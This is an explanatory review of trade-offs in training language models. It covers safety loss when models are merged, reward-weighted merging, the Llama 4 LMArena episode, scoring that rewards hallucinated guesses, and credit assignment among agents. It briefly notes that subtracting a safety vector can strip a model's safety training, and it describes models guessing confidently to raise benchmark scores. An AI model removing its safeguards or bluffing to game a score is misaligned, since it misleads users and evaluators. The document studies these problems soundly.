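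The clearest figures on dilution come from merging chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, varying the base model's share of the merge from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell and then levelled off at about the base models' scores, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

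The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable for a hobbyist's model, but a company that deploys the merged model as a safe assistant needs it to be safer than the base. The flat knowledge scores show that merging added no dangerous knowledge, but they are weak evidence that the merged models are safe, because safety training mostly affects whether a model reveals the knowledge it already has.

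*AlignMerge* (2025) tested the more common case, in which the other models are specialists. It merged an instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained model and one or more specialists in each of five families, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Its method limits how far the merge can move the weights in directions that matter for safety. The merged models produced less toxic text than those made by averaging, TIES or two methods designed to protect safety, and were about as useful as the best specialist. This suggests that the other methods lost some safety they could have kept. The toxicity results are better evidence than some of the paper's other measures, such as drift away from a region of weights that it defines as safe, because the method directly controls those measures.

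Merging can also repair safety that fine-tuning has damaged. *SafeMERGE* (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on mathematics or medical questions, then restored their safety by merging only selected layers. The merged Llama-3.1 scored 78.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K, higher than before the merge, and was less harmful than the original chat model. The loss of safety in fine-tuning was therefore avoidable. Merging layers without selecting them made the models less useful.

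Average scores can hide a loss of safety. The main score in MergeBench averages the share of performance that a merged model keeps on each task, so a model that kept its coding and mathematics skills but stopped refusing many harmful requests could still score well. Developers need to check safety separately after every merge. They also need to check the models they start from. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that careless merging can pass on or amplify security weaknesses in any of those models.

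The same survey points out that people can deliberately remove safety training with this arithmetic, since subtracting a safety vector from a safe model can recover an unsafe one. Ilharco and colleagues had already used subtraction to reduce a harmful trait. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on general language ability.

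### Merging models trained on different rewards

Merging has come much closer to joint training when the specialists do the same task for different rewards. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started with one pre-trained model and trained a copy on each reward. They then took weighted averages of the copies' weights. With two copies, θ₁ and θ₂, the merged model is

(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

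and moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a range of compromises. Developers can choose among these by testing them, without training again. If they add up the rewards instead, each new set of reward weights needs its own training run.

The method relies on *linear mode connectivity*, the condition that, for every reward and every λ, the merged model scores at least as well as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores. Suppose one specialist scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for factual accuracy, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9. An equal merge of the two must then score at least 0.7 on both. When the condition holds, merging is at least as good on average as choosing a specialist at random for each user, and no user has to receive one of the extremes.

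The condition isn't guaranteed to hold, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Rame et al. prove that it approximately holds under simplifying assumptions that are plausible when the copies stay close together. It fails for networks trained from scratch, because two such networks can learn the same skill with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them then mixes unrelated neurons. Even starting from the same model may not be enough. He et al. cite earlier work in which merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat did serious damage, although both models come from Llama 2.

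To compare against joint training, the researchers trained separate models on several weighted sums of two rewards and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better.

| Task | Merged weights | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Describing images | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The summarising models came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Joint training was slightly better on news, while merging was slightly better on Reddit posts. Merging needed only two training runs to trace each front of trade-offs between the two rewards.

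In image generation, merging did better than joint training. Two copies of a model were trained on different measures of visual appeal. Merging them with 10% or 20% of the weight on the second copy produced a model that scored higher than the first copy on the first copy's own measure, so here the objectives helped each other.

Finding objects in photographs was harder. Training for small objects made the model worse at large ones, and merging specialists in small, medium and large objects with equal weights only recovered the starting model's performance. Joint training did no better, so this looks more like a real trade-off between object sizes.

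The specialists in these experiments differed only in their rewards, while Yadav and colleagues merged specialists in 7 to 11 different tasks. That probably explains much of the difference in how close merging came to joint training. A study by He and colleagues found that joint training was better for the specialists' own skills when the tasks were balanced and didn't conflict. But merged models often kept more of the base model's general ability, so a developer who cares about tasks outside the training data may prefer merging even when joint training is possible.

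### Mixing policies as the model writes

Rame and colleagues also tried averaging the predictions of two image-captioning specialists instead of their weights. This worked better but took twice as much computation because both models had to run. Liang and colleagues train a model for this kind of mixing from the start. Their method, PRISM, combines a policy for each reward and does the mixing at every token (a word or part of a word).

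All the policies share one language model. What distinguishes them is a *prefix*, a short learned input that the model receives along with the user's question. Each reward has its own prefix, and a further one learns to favour responses that fail on any of the rewards. Before writing a token, the model runs with every prefix in parallel, and each run gives every possible token a score, called a logit. With three rewards, PRISM combines these into

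z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + α₃z₃ − γz₋

where z₁ to z₃ are the scores from the reward policies and z₋ is the score from the failure policy. The weights must satisfy α₁ + α₂ + α₃ − γ = 1.

In one test, Liang and colleagues set the weights to 0.55 for correctness, 0.25 each for format and length, and 0.05 for the failure policy, whose score is subtracted. Suppose one token scores 3 for correctness, another scores 3 for format, and both score 1 from every other policy. The first token gets 2.1 in total and the second 1.5. Swapping the correctness and format weights would swap these totals, so developers can shift the balance while the model is in use, without retraining it. In the test, giving correctness, format or length the largest weight produced the best result on that reward.

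PRISM mixes the policies during training as well. The combined policy generates the practice responses, and each reward policy trains on them using only its own reward. When each policy generated its own practice responses instead, tool-use accuracy fell from 53.5% to 52.5%.

PRISM is closer to adding rewards than its slogan, to mix policies and not rewards, suggests. In the idealised mathematics behind it, each reward policy comes from the same kind of training step as in the covariance law, which multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηR) for a reward R and step size η. Multiplying the policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, adds up the weighted rewards in the exponent. Without the failure policy, the result is exactly what an ideal update on the weighted sum of rewards would give. In the earlier example of a right but long response and a wrong but short one, equal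 weights would still make the right response less likely. Any advantage over adding rewards must therefore come from the failure policy or from easier training in practice.

The experiments show such an advantage, though it is mostly small. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to use tools, PRISM reached 53.5% overall accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO, the best method that adds rewards together. The two were almost equal on a stricter measure of accuracy. As the researchers introduced rewards for format and length, PRISM kept nearly all its correctness, while GDPO's fell.

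Results on the same Qwen model also suggest that some of the loss from combining helpfulness and harmlessness is avoidable. PRISM scored higher than the reward-adding methods on both objectives in all three test sets. On one test set, it scored 3.17 for helpfulness and 3.65 for harmlessness, while the other methods scored at most 3.03 and 3.49.

Liang and colleagues report that PRISM beat the best alternative by 8.0 points on science questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this figure is probably a mistake. It was calculated using an average of 58.45 on the harder question set, while the three scores in that average have a mean of 47.62. Using 47.62 instead reduces the gain to about 2.6 points.

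PRISM also doesn't fully separate the objectives, because every reward policy updates the shared language model, where their gradients can still conflict. Only the failure policy is confined to its own prefix. Running the policies in parallel limits the delay for users, but computation and memory still grow with the number of policies. Three rewards require four runs per token, while a model with merged weights needs only one. Liang and colleagues did not compare PRISM with merged weights, so it is unclear whether the extra computation produces a better compromise than Rewarded soups would.

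## Benchmark scores against other qualities

By the end of training, developers usually have several versions of a model and must choose one to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that these versions tend to be about equally good overall but better at different tasks. A clear lead on a *benchmark*, a standard test for comparing models, can then decide which version is released. The benchmark in effect becomes an objective even if no training reward includes it, and qualities it doesn't measure can suffer.

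### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost and cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this rating put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the entry's label described it as optimised for conversation. Interconnects' *Llama 4* notes that many people had found Maverick's behaviour on LMArena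 drastically different from its behaviour elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. The behaviour differed because the model Meta entered on LMArena was not the one it released.

Within days, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected of developers, and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the released version to the leaderboard and said it was updating its policies to prevent similar confusion.

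In the published contests, the experimental version consistently wrote longer responses with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version did much worse. The news site AINews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta's announcement combined the price and test scores of one model with the popularity of another, and nobody could download a model that had all three. The announcement doesn't show whether such a model was possible. Meta gave only the LMArena rating for the experimental version, so we don't know what that version lost in accuracy or other qualities, or whether better training could have avoided the loss.

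### Choosing among private variants

Singh and colleagues analysed data on about 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that LMArena let some companies test several variants privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena's main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which, as they acknowledge, competes with these companies and enters its own models on the leaderboard.

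Choosing the highest score among several variants of a model exaggerates its quality, even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating is its true rating plus some luck, because it depends on which prompts and voters the variant gets. If the luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of two ratings is on average 0.56σ too high, the highest of 10 is 1.5σ too high, and the highest of 27 is 2σ too high.

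To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. This gap is about twice what luck alone would typically produce, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

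The researchers also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena, now called Arena, objected that the simulation just drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper describes simulating contests and fitting Bradley–Terry ratings to them, so this objection may apply to an earlier version. Arena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

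The two sides are partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, considers identical submissions, for which any gain must be luck and disappears with new votes. But if the variants really differ, the winner may also have a style that voters like, and it will keep that advantage with new votes.

Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose ratings vary independently with general quality (standard deviation 10 points), style (20 points) and luck (5 points). The figure for luck roughly matches Arena's estimate, but the other two are invented. The combined standard deviation is about 23 points, so the winner's rating should be about 46 points above average. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so about 35 of those points come from style, 9 from quality and 2 from luck. Arena would be right that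 luck hardly matters, but most of the winner's lead would have nothing to do with general quality. If the style that voters liked also made responses less accurate, the company could choose a less accurate model.

LMArena defends the practice itself, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if early testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if the developer wants to maximise votes. It is less convincing if people use the ranking to choose a model for medical questions or programming, where a voter may not notice a mistake. Even a developer who cares only about votes gains an unfair advantage if competitors can't test as many variants.

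Singh and colleagues recommend that LMArena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. Publishing every score would let readers correct for luck, but it wouldn't stop developers from choosing a model for its style.

### Training on the leaderboard's data

Companies with models on the leaderboard also receive visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. This is useful because some prompts repeat. In January, 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere had received in December 2024 appeared again word for word.

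To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of LMArena data. They measured how often GPT-4o preferred each copy's responses to those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult LMArena prompts. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

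| Share of LMArena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The leaderboard data more than doubled the win rate without improving the MMLU score. Singh and colleagues describe this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model improves on one test without becoming better in general. The experiment is weaker evidence of interference. The MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points with the most leaderboard data, and by more with less of it, so the differences could be due to chance. The copies may also have become better at answering open-ended questions, which MMLU doesn't measure.

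### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A benchmark can favour the wrong behaviour even if nobody customises a model for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models keep stating plausible falsehoods (hallucinations). Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. For example, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday still scores higher on average by naming a date, because it will be right about once in 365 times.

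OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores 2 points higher than the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model could have closed the gap by guessing on the questions it left unanswered and getting 4% of them right. Its accuracy is probably lower because it didn't guess, and the gap doesn't show that it has less knowledge.

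### A penalty for wrong answers

The standard remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L.

This is above 0 when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 80% sure then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it would earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining earn the same on average. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 give penalties of 1 and 9.

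A very small penalty for wrong answers would have changed the SimpleQA ranking. If each wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L, so the newer model leads once L is above about 0.04. With a penalty of 1, the scores are −51 and −4. Both models would have scored higher, at zero, by answering no questions, although neither had been told about a penalty.

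Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does best under some penalties, and one that usually guesses does best under others. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well under all of them by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high. They also want this scoring added to the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if it counts for little on leaderboards.

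### Evidence from benchmarks and models

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by popular leaderboards, including GPQA for science questions and SWE-bench for fixing software. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses from 1 to 10, but the model may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contains errors. Some of the other nine also use a language model to grade answers, and it can occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

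Some months later, the same researchers tested how the scoring would affect a developer's choices. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores per question without and with this check:

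| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

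The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, this share fell from 28% to 9%, while accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check, even though it prevented almost two wrong answers for every correct answer it lost.

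With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score whether or not the question stated the rule. Stating the rule also raised every model's score without the check. For example, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18.

When the instructions set no penalty for mistakes, the model picks the better of its two answers if they disagree, instead of abstaining. The small gains in the third column come from having a second attempt, so they don't show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

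The models remained overconfident even when told the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so never answering would have scored higher. Scoring with penalties can reveal this problem, but a model also needs well-calibrated confidence to respond correctly to the penalty.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues show that hallucinations begin when a model is trained to predict text, not with benchmark scoring. The model will make some errors even if its training data contain none, because some facts follow no pattern it could learn. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach it to abstain, and the argument about scoring is meant to explain why developers haven't done this more thoroughly.

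The evidence for that explanation is indirect. The SimpleQA experiment shows which method a developer would choose under each scoring rule, but it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused developers to release models that guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. A stronger test would have developers train and select models under both scoring rules, then compare how often the resulting models hallucinate in ordinary use.

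Stating the penalty may also do little to reduce guessing in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. Tests with hidden penalties are closer to ordinary use in this respect, but someone has to decide how serious each mistake is, since a wrong guess about an acronym usually matters less than one about a lift's weight limit.

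Dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also leaves out useful alternatives, such as saying that a birthday is probably in autumn or asking which of two people the user means. Better tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because when a model's web search fails, guessing still improves its expected score under ordinary scoring.

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Developers of language model benchmarks have been slower to adopt them. In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues cited a recent "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but still described accuracy as the dominant headline score. The net score sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, which is too low for some uses and too high for others.

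### Reasoning against following instructions

Training for higher scores in mathematics and coding can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. For example, a user might ask for a solution in no more than three sentences. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct response of ten sentences gets the same reward as a correct response of three. If longer reasoning also makes correct answers more likely, training will favour responses that exceed the limit.

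Meta dealt with this problem in Llama 4 Behemoth, the larger model it used to help train Maverick, by varying the system instructions during reinforcement learning. It called this "crucial" for keeping the model's ability to follow instructions in reasoning and coding. This suggests that some of the loss was avoidable, but Meta did not publish scores comparing training with and without the varied instructions, so the size of the loss and the benefit of the remedy are unknown.

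Meta also found interference in the other direction. It trained Maverick with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then reinforcement learning, then preference training. Meta reports that supervised fine-tuning and preference training can restrict what the model tries during reinforcement learning, which lowers its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of Maverick's fine-tuning examples, which other Llama models had judged easy, and kept the preference stage light. For Behemoth, it removed 95% of the examples. Meta says this approach gave Maverick a good balance between intelligence and conversation, but its use of a separate chat version on LMArena suggests that the released model still lost some appeal to voters.

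## Teams of agents tuned on separate task metrics

A good benchmark score can also mislead developers who build a system from several agents and tune each one on its own metric. Suppose a company builds a question-answering system from a retriever, which searches for documents, and an answering agent, which reads them and writes the answer. The answering agent is always wrong if the documents lack the needed evidence, and extra documents distract it. (These figures are invented.)

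| Documents | Evidence found | Right answers, given the evidence | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 20 | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |

Developers who tune the retriever on how often it finds the evidence will set it to return 20 documents, which lowers the system's accuracy by 5.5 points. This loss is avoidable because users want right answers and don't separately care how much evidence the retriever finds.

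*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in a real system. As the number of documents increased from 1 to 25, the overall score rose from 0.340 to a peak of 0.365 at 10 documents, then fell to 0.347. A metric that counted only the evidence found would have been highest at 25, since adding documents can't remove evidence.

### When a local reward is safe to raise

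The reward for one part of a system is its *local reward*, and the reward for the final result is the *global reward*. To prevent the retriever's problem, any change that raises a part's local reward must also raise the result of the whole, or at least not lower it. Wu and colleagues call this *local-global alignment*. In symbols, let y and y′ be two possible outputs of a part for the same input, r its local reward and R the global reward. The condition is that

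if r(y) ≥ r(y′), then E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′],

where E averages over whatever the later parts of the system might do.

Whether a local reward meets this condition depends on the other parts of the system. If the company improves the answering agent so that it is right 85% of the time with 20 documents, the system's accuracy with 20 documents rises to about 81%. The setting that scores higher on the retriever's old metric is then also the better one for the system. This becomes true once the answering agent's accuracy with 20 documents passes about 76%, assuming that its accuracy with 5 stays the same.

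Developers can always meet the condition by giving every agent the global reward. But this makes learning slow, because a retriever that finds exactly the right documents still gets no reward if the answering agent makes a mistake. The more agents there are, the less each one's reward depends on its own actions.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

A *difference reward* removes much of this noise. If G is the global reward and a the actions of all the agents, agent i receives

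Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default).

The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount.

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* applies difference rewards to agents that choose which night of the week to visit a bar. In a simplified version with one night, each of n visitors gets 10 − n units of enjoyment, so total enjoyment is n(10 − n). The total is highest, at 25, with 5 visitors. If agents care only about their own enjoyment, a sixth will come because it gets 4, although the total falls to 24. Agents keep coming until there are 9 visitors and the total is only 9. A difference reward instead gives each agent the total enjoyment minus what the total would be if that agent stayed at home, which is 11 − 2n for the nth visitor. The fifth gets 1 and the sixth would get −1, so attendance stops at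 5.

When each agent chooses one of seven nights to attend, it can calculate its difference reward from the attendance on that night alone. The total reward for the week also depends on what everyone did on the other six nights. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* reports that all difference rewards are aligned with the global reward, and that agents usually learn much more easily from them than from a shared reward.

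Finding out what would have happened without the agent's action is difficult. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that it requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that developers can reset. Choosing the default action for comparison can also be hard. One alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, subtracts the average result over all the actions the agent might have taken.

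*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward to train pairs of language models on mathematics problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Thinker's reward is based on the pair's result minus the Solver's result when answering alone. If the Solver would have been right without help, the Thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would reward the Thinker even if its reasoning was useless.

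With GRPO training, the difference reward raised MATH-500 accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward on all four models tested. Across all the mathematics tests, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons, but some results varied widely. On one small set of competition problems, it raised a Llama model's accuracy from 25% to 35% and lowered a Qwen model's from 57.5% to 45%. The difference reward also needed extra Solver runs, so the two methods did not use equal computation. The researchers could not define the Solver's own reward this way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score.

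Developers can also compare an agent's alternative outputs without removing the agent. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes C3, which samples several outputs from one agent in the same situation and continues the run from each one to the final reward.

### An auction among simple agents

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using a market to assign credit. Each agent can perform only one action, such as moving left. At every step, all the agents bid for the right to act. The highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid. It then collects any reward from the environment and sells the new situation to the winner of the next auction. With a discount factor γ, its profit is

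reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now).

Suppose finishing a task earns 0.8 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent that can complete the last step bids 0.8 for the right to take it. An agent that can bring the task to that point expects to receive 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it bids 0.72. An agent whose action leads to a dead end bids 0 and loses. Each honest bid equals the action value for the whole task, so the highest bidder is the agent with the best action. Unlike Q-decomposition, the auction doesn't need an arbitrator to add up values.

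Charging the winner the second-highest bid encourages honest bids, because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. An agent that bids more than an action is worth may overpay, and one that bids less may miss a profitable turn.

But bad outcomes can also be stable. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one agent, which bids 100, and 2 to another, which bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. The bid of 100 also makes the previous agent's action look far too valuable, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

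Chang and colleagues remedy this by creating at least two copies of every agent. If the copies bid honestly, the top two bids are equal, so the winner pays what it bid. They prove that honest bidding is then a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own bid. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that equilibrium.

In a test with a chain of six positions and a reward only at the far end, the most successful version with copies found the best route, while agents without copies did not. In another test, the agents had three pre-trained skills for moving between two rooms. When the researchers moved the reward from a green goal to a blue one, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. Both environments were small and had a clear global reward, and none of the agents was a language model.

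### How Optimas learns local rewards

Optimas applies local-global alignment to systems built from language models, retrievers and other tools. It learns a local reward for each component in three steps:

1. Run the system up to the component and sample two different outputs from it.
2. Continue from each output through the rest of the system, more than once if later components behave randomly, and average the final scores.
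3. Train the local reward to score the output with the higher average above the other.

Training teaches a local reward r to score a better output y⁺ above a worse one y⁻ by reducing the loss −ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if the two outputs get the same score, 0.13 if the better output scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. In the invented example, the local reward would learn to prefer 5 documents to 20. The local rewards share one language model with 8 billion parameters, which has a separate output for each component.

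Optimas then picks a component at random and tunes it to raise its local reward. It searches for better prompts, trains models with reinforcement learning, and samples settings such as which language model to use. It keeps the change only if the whole system improves on a small validation set, which had 20 examples in the experiments. After each accepted change, it collects new pairs of outputs and updates the local rewards. Without these updates, a retriever could still be tuned to a reward that suited the old answering agent.

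Checking one component at a time can still miss a better combination. Suppose the company could replace its answering agent with one that is right 85% of the time whether it receives 5 or 20 documents. Switching to the new agent but staying with 5 documents would lower the system's accuracy from 72% to 68%. Keeping the old agent but switching to 20 documents would lower it to 66.5%. Optimas would reject each change, although making both would raise accuracy to about 81%. Wu and colleagues prove only that, under certain assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component helps.

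### What Optimas gained

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems and compared it with methods that tune only some kinds of settings, such as prompts or the choice of model. The table gives the highest score that any of these methods reached:

| Task | Before tuning | Best other method | Optimas | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Amazon products | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 99 |
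| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 500 |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 96 |
| Questions needing several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Programming | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 70 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, which tunes prompts, added 11 points to the score on questions that require several documents but lowered the Amazon score from 21.2 to 18.2. TextGrad, which also tunes prompts, lowered the score on the same multi-document questions from 33.8 to 24.9. Both methods ran the whole system about as many times as Optimas did.

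The gains on Amazon products and programming each amount to only about two test items. The paper's average relative gain of 11.9% over the best alternative is slightly too high because it is calculated against the untuned system for Amazon products and TextGrad for programming, although another score was higher in both cases. Using the highest other score for every task gives about 10.6%.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of alignment, because Optimas could change more kinds of settings than most of the other methods. A better test, run on two of the systems, varied how well one component's local reward matched the global reward. Better-aligned rewards usually led to higher final scores.

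Given two outputs, the learned rewards ranked the one with the better expected final score higher only 78% of the time on average. Accuracy ranged from 65% on medical questions, where Optimas gained least over the best alternative, to 91% on programming. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance, so asking a language model to judge each component's work would have been a poor substitute.

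A local reward aligned with the global one also inherits any faults in it. On questions that required several documents, the local reward came to score short answers higher. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the global score, F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer. If users wanted explanations, Optimas would have tuned the system away from providing them.

### Losses in teams that share a goal

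Most experiments on teams of language-model agents assign roles through prompts instead of training each agent on its own metric. They show how agents with different roles affect each other, but not how much separate tuning would add to those effects.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and similar amounts of computation. The agents in each team shared a task and a goal, so conflicting goals can't explain the cases where teams did worse than single agents.

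| Task | Change in score compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because agents could research different parts of a question at the same time, while a single agent ran out of steps before it had researched widely enough. In Minecraft, a single agent could craft a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. One kind of team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its limited computation on messages. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded on more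 than about 45% of tasks.

Errors spread most when agents worked independently and their outputs were joined without checks. Kim and colleagues estimate that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central agent checked the work. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures rather than the number of wrong answers. Across tasks, the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents.

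Teams can also fail to use their best member's knowledge. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert's performance even when they were told which agent was the expert. The agents compromised instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did worse. Compromising also made teams more robust to a member that gave deliberately bad input, so a team that always deferred might be easier to mislead.

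Some apparent benefits of teamwork may come from extra computation. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) tested a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. The team used two to three times as much computation as a single agent and got the same score, 0.739. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes more favourable cases, in which agents corrected each other through debate or divided material too long for one agent to read.

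### Business goals against ethics

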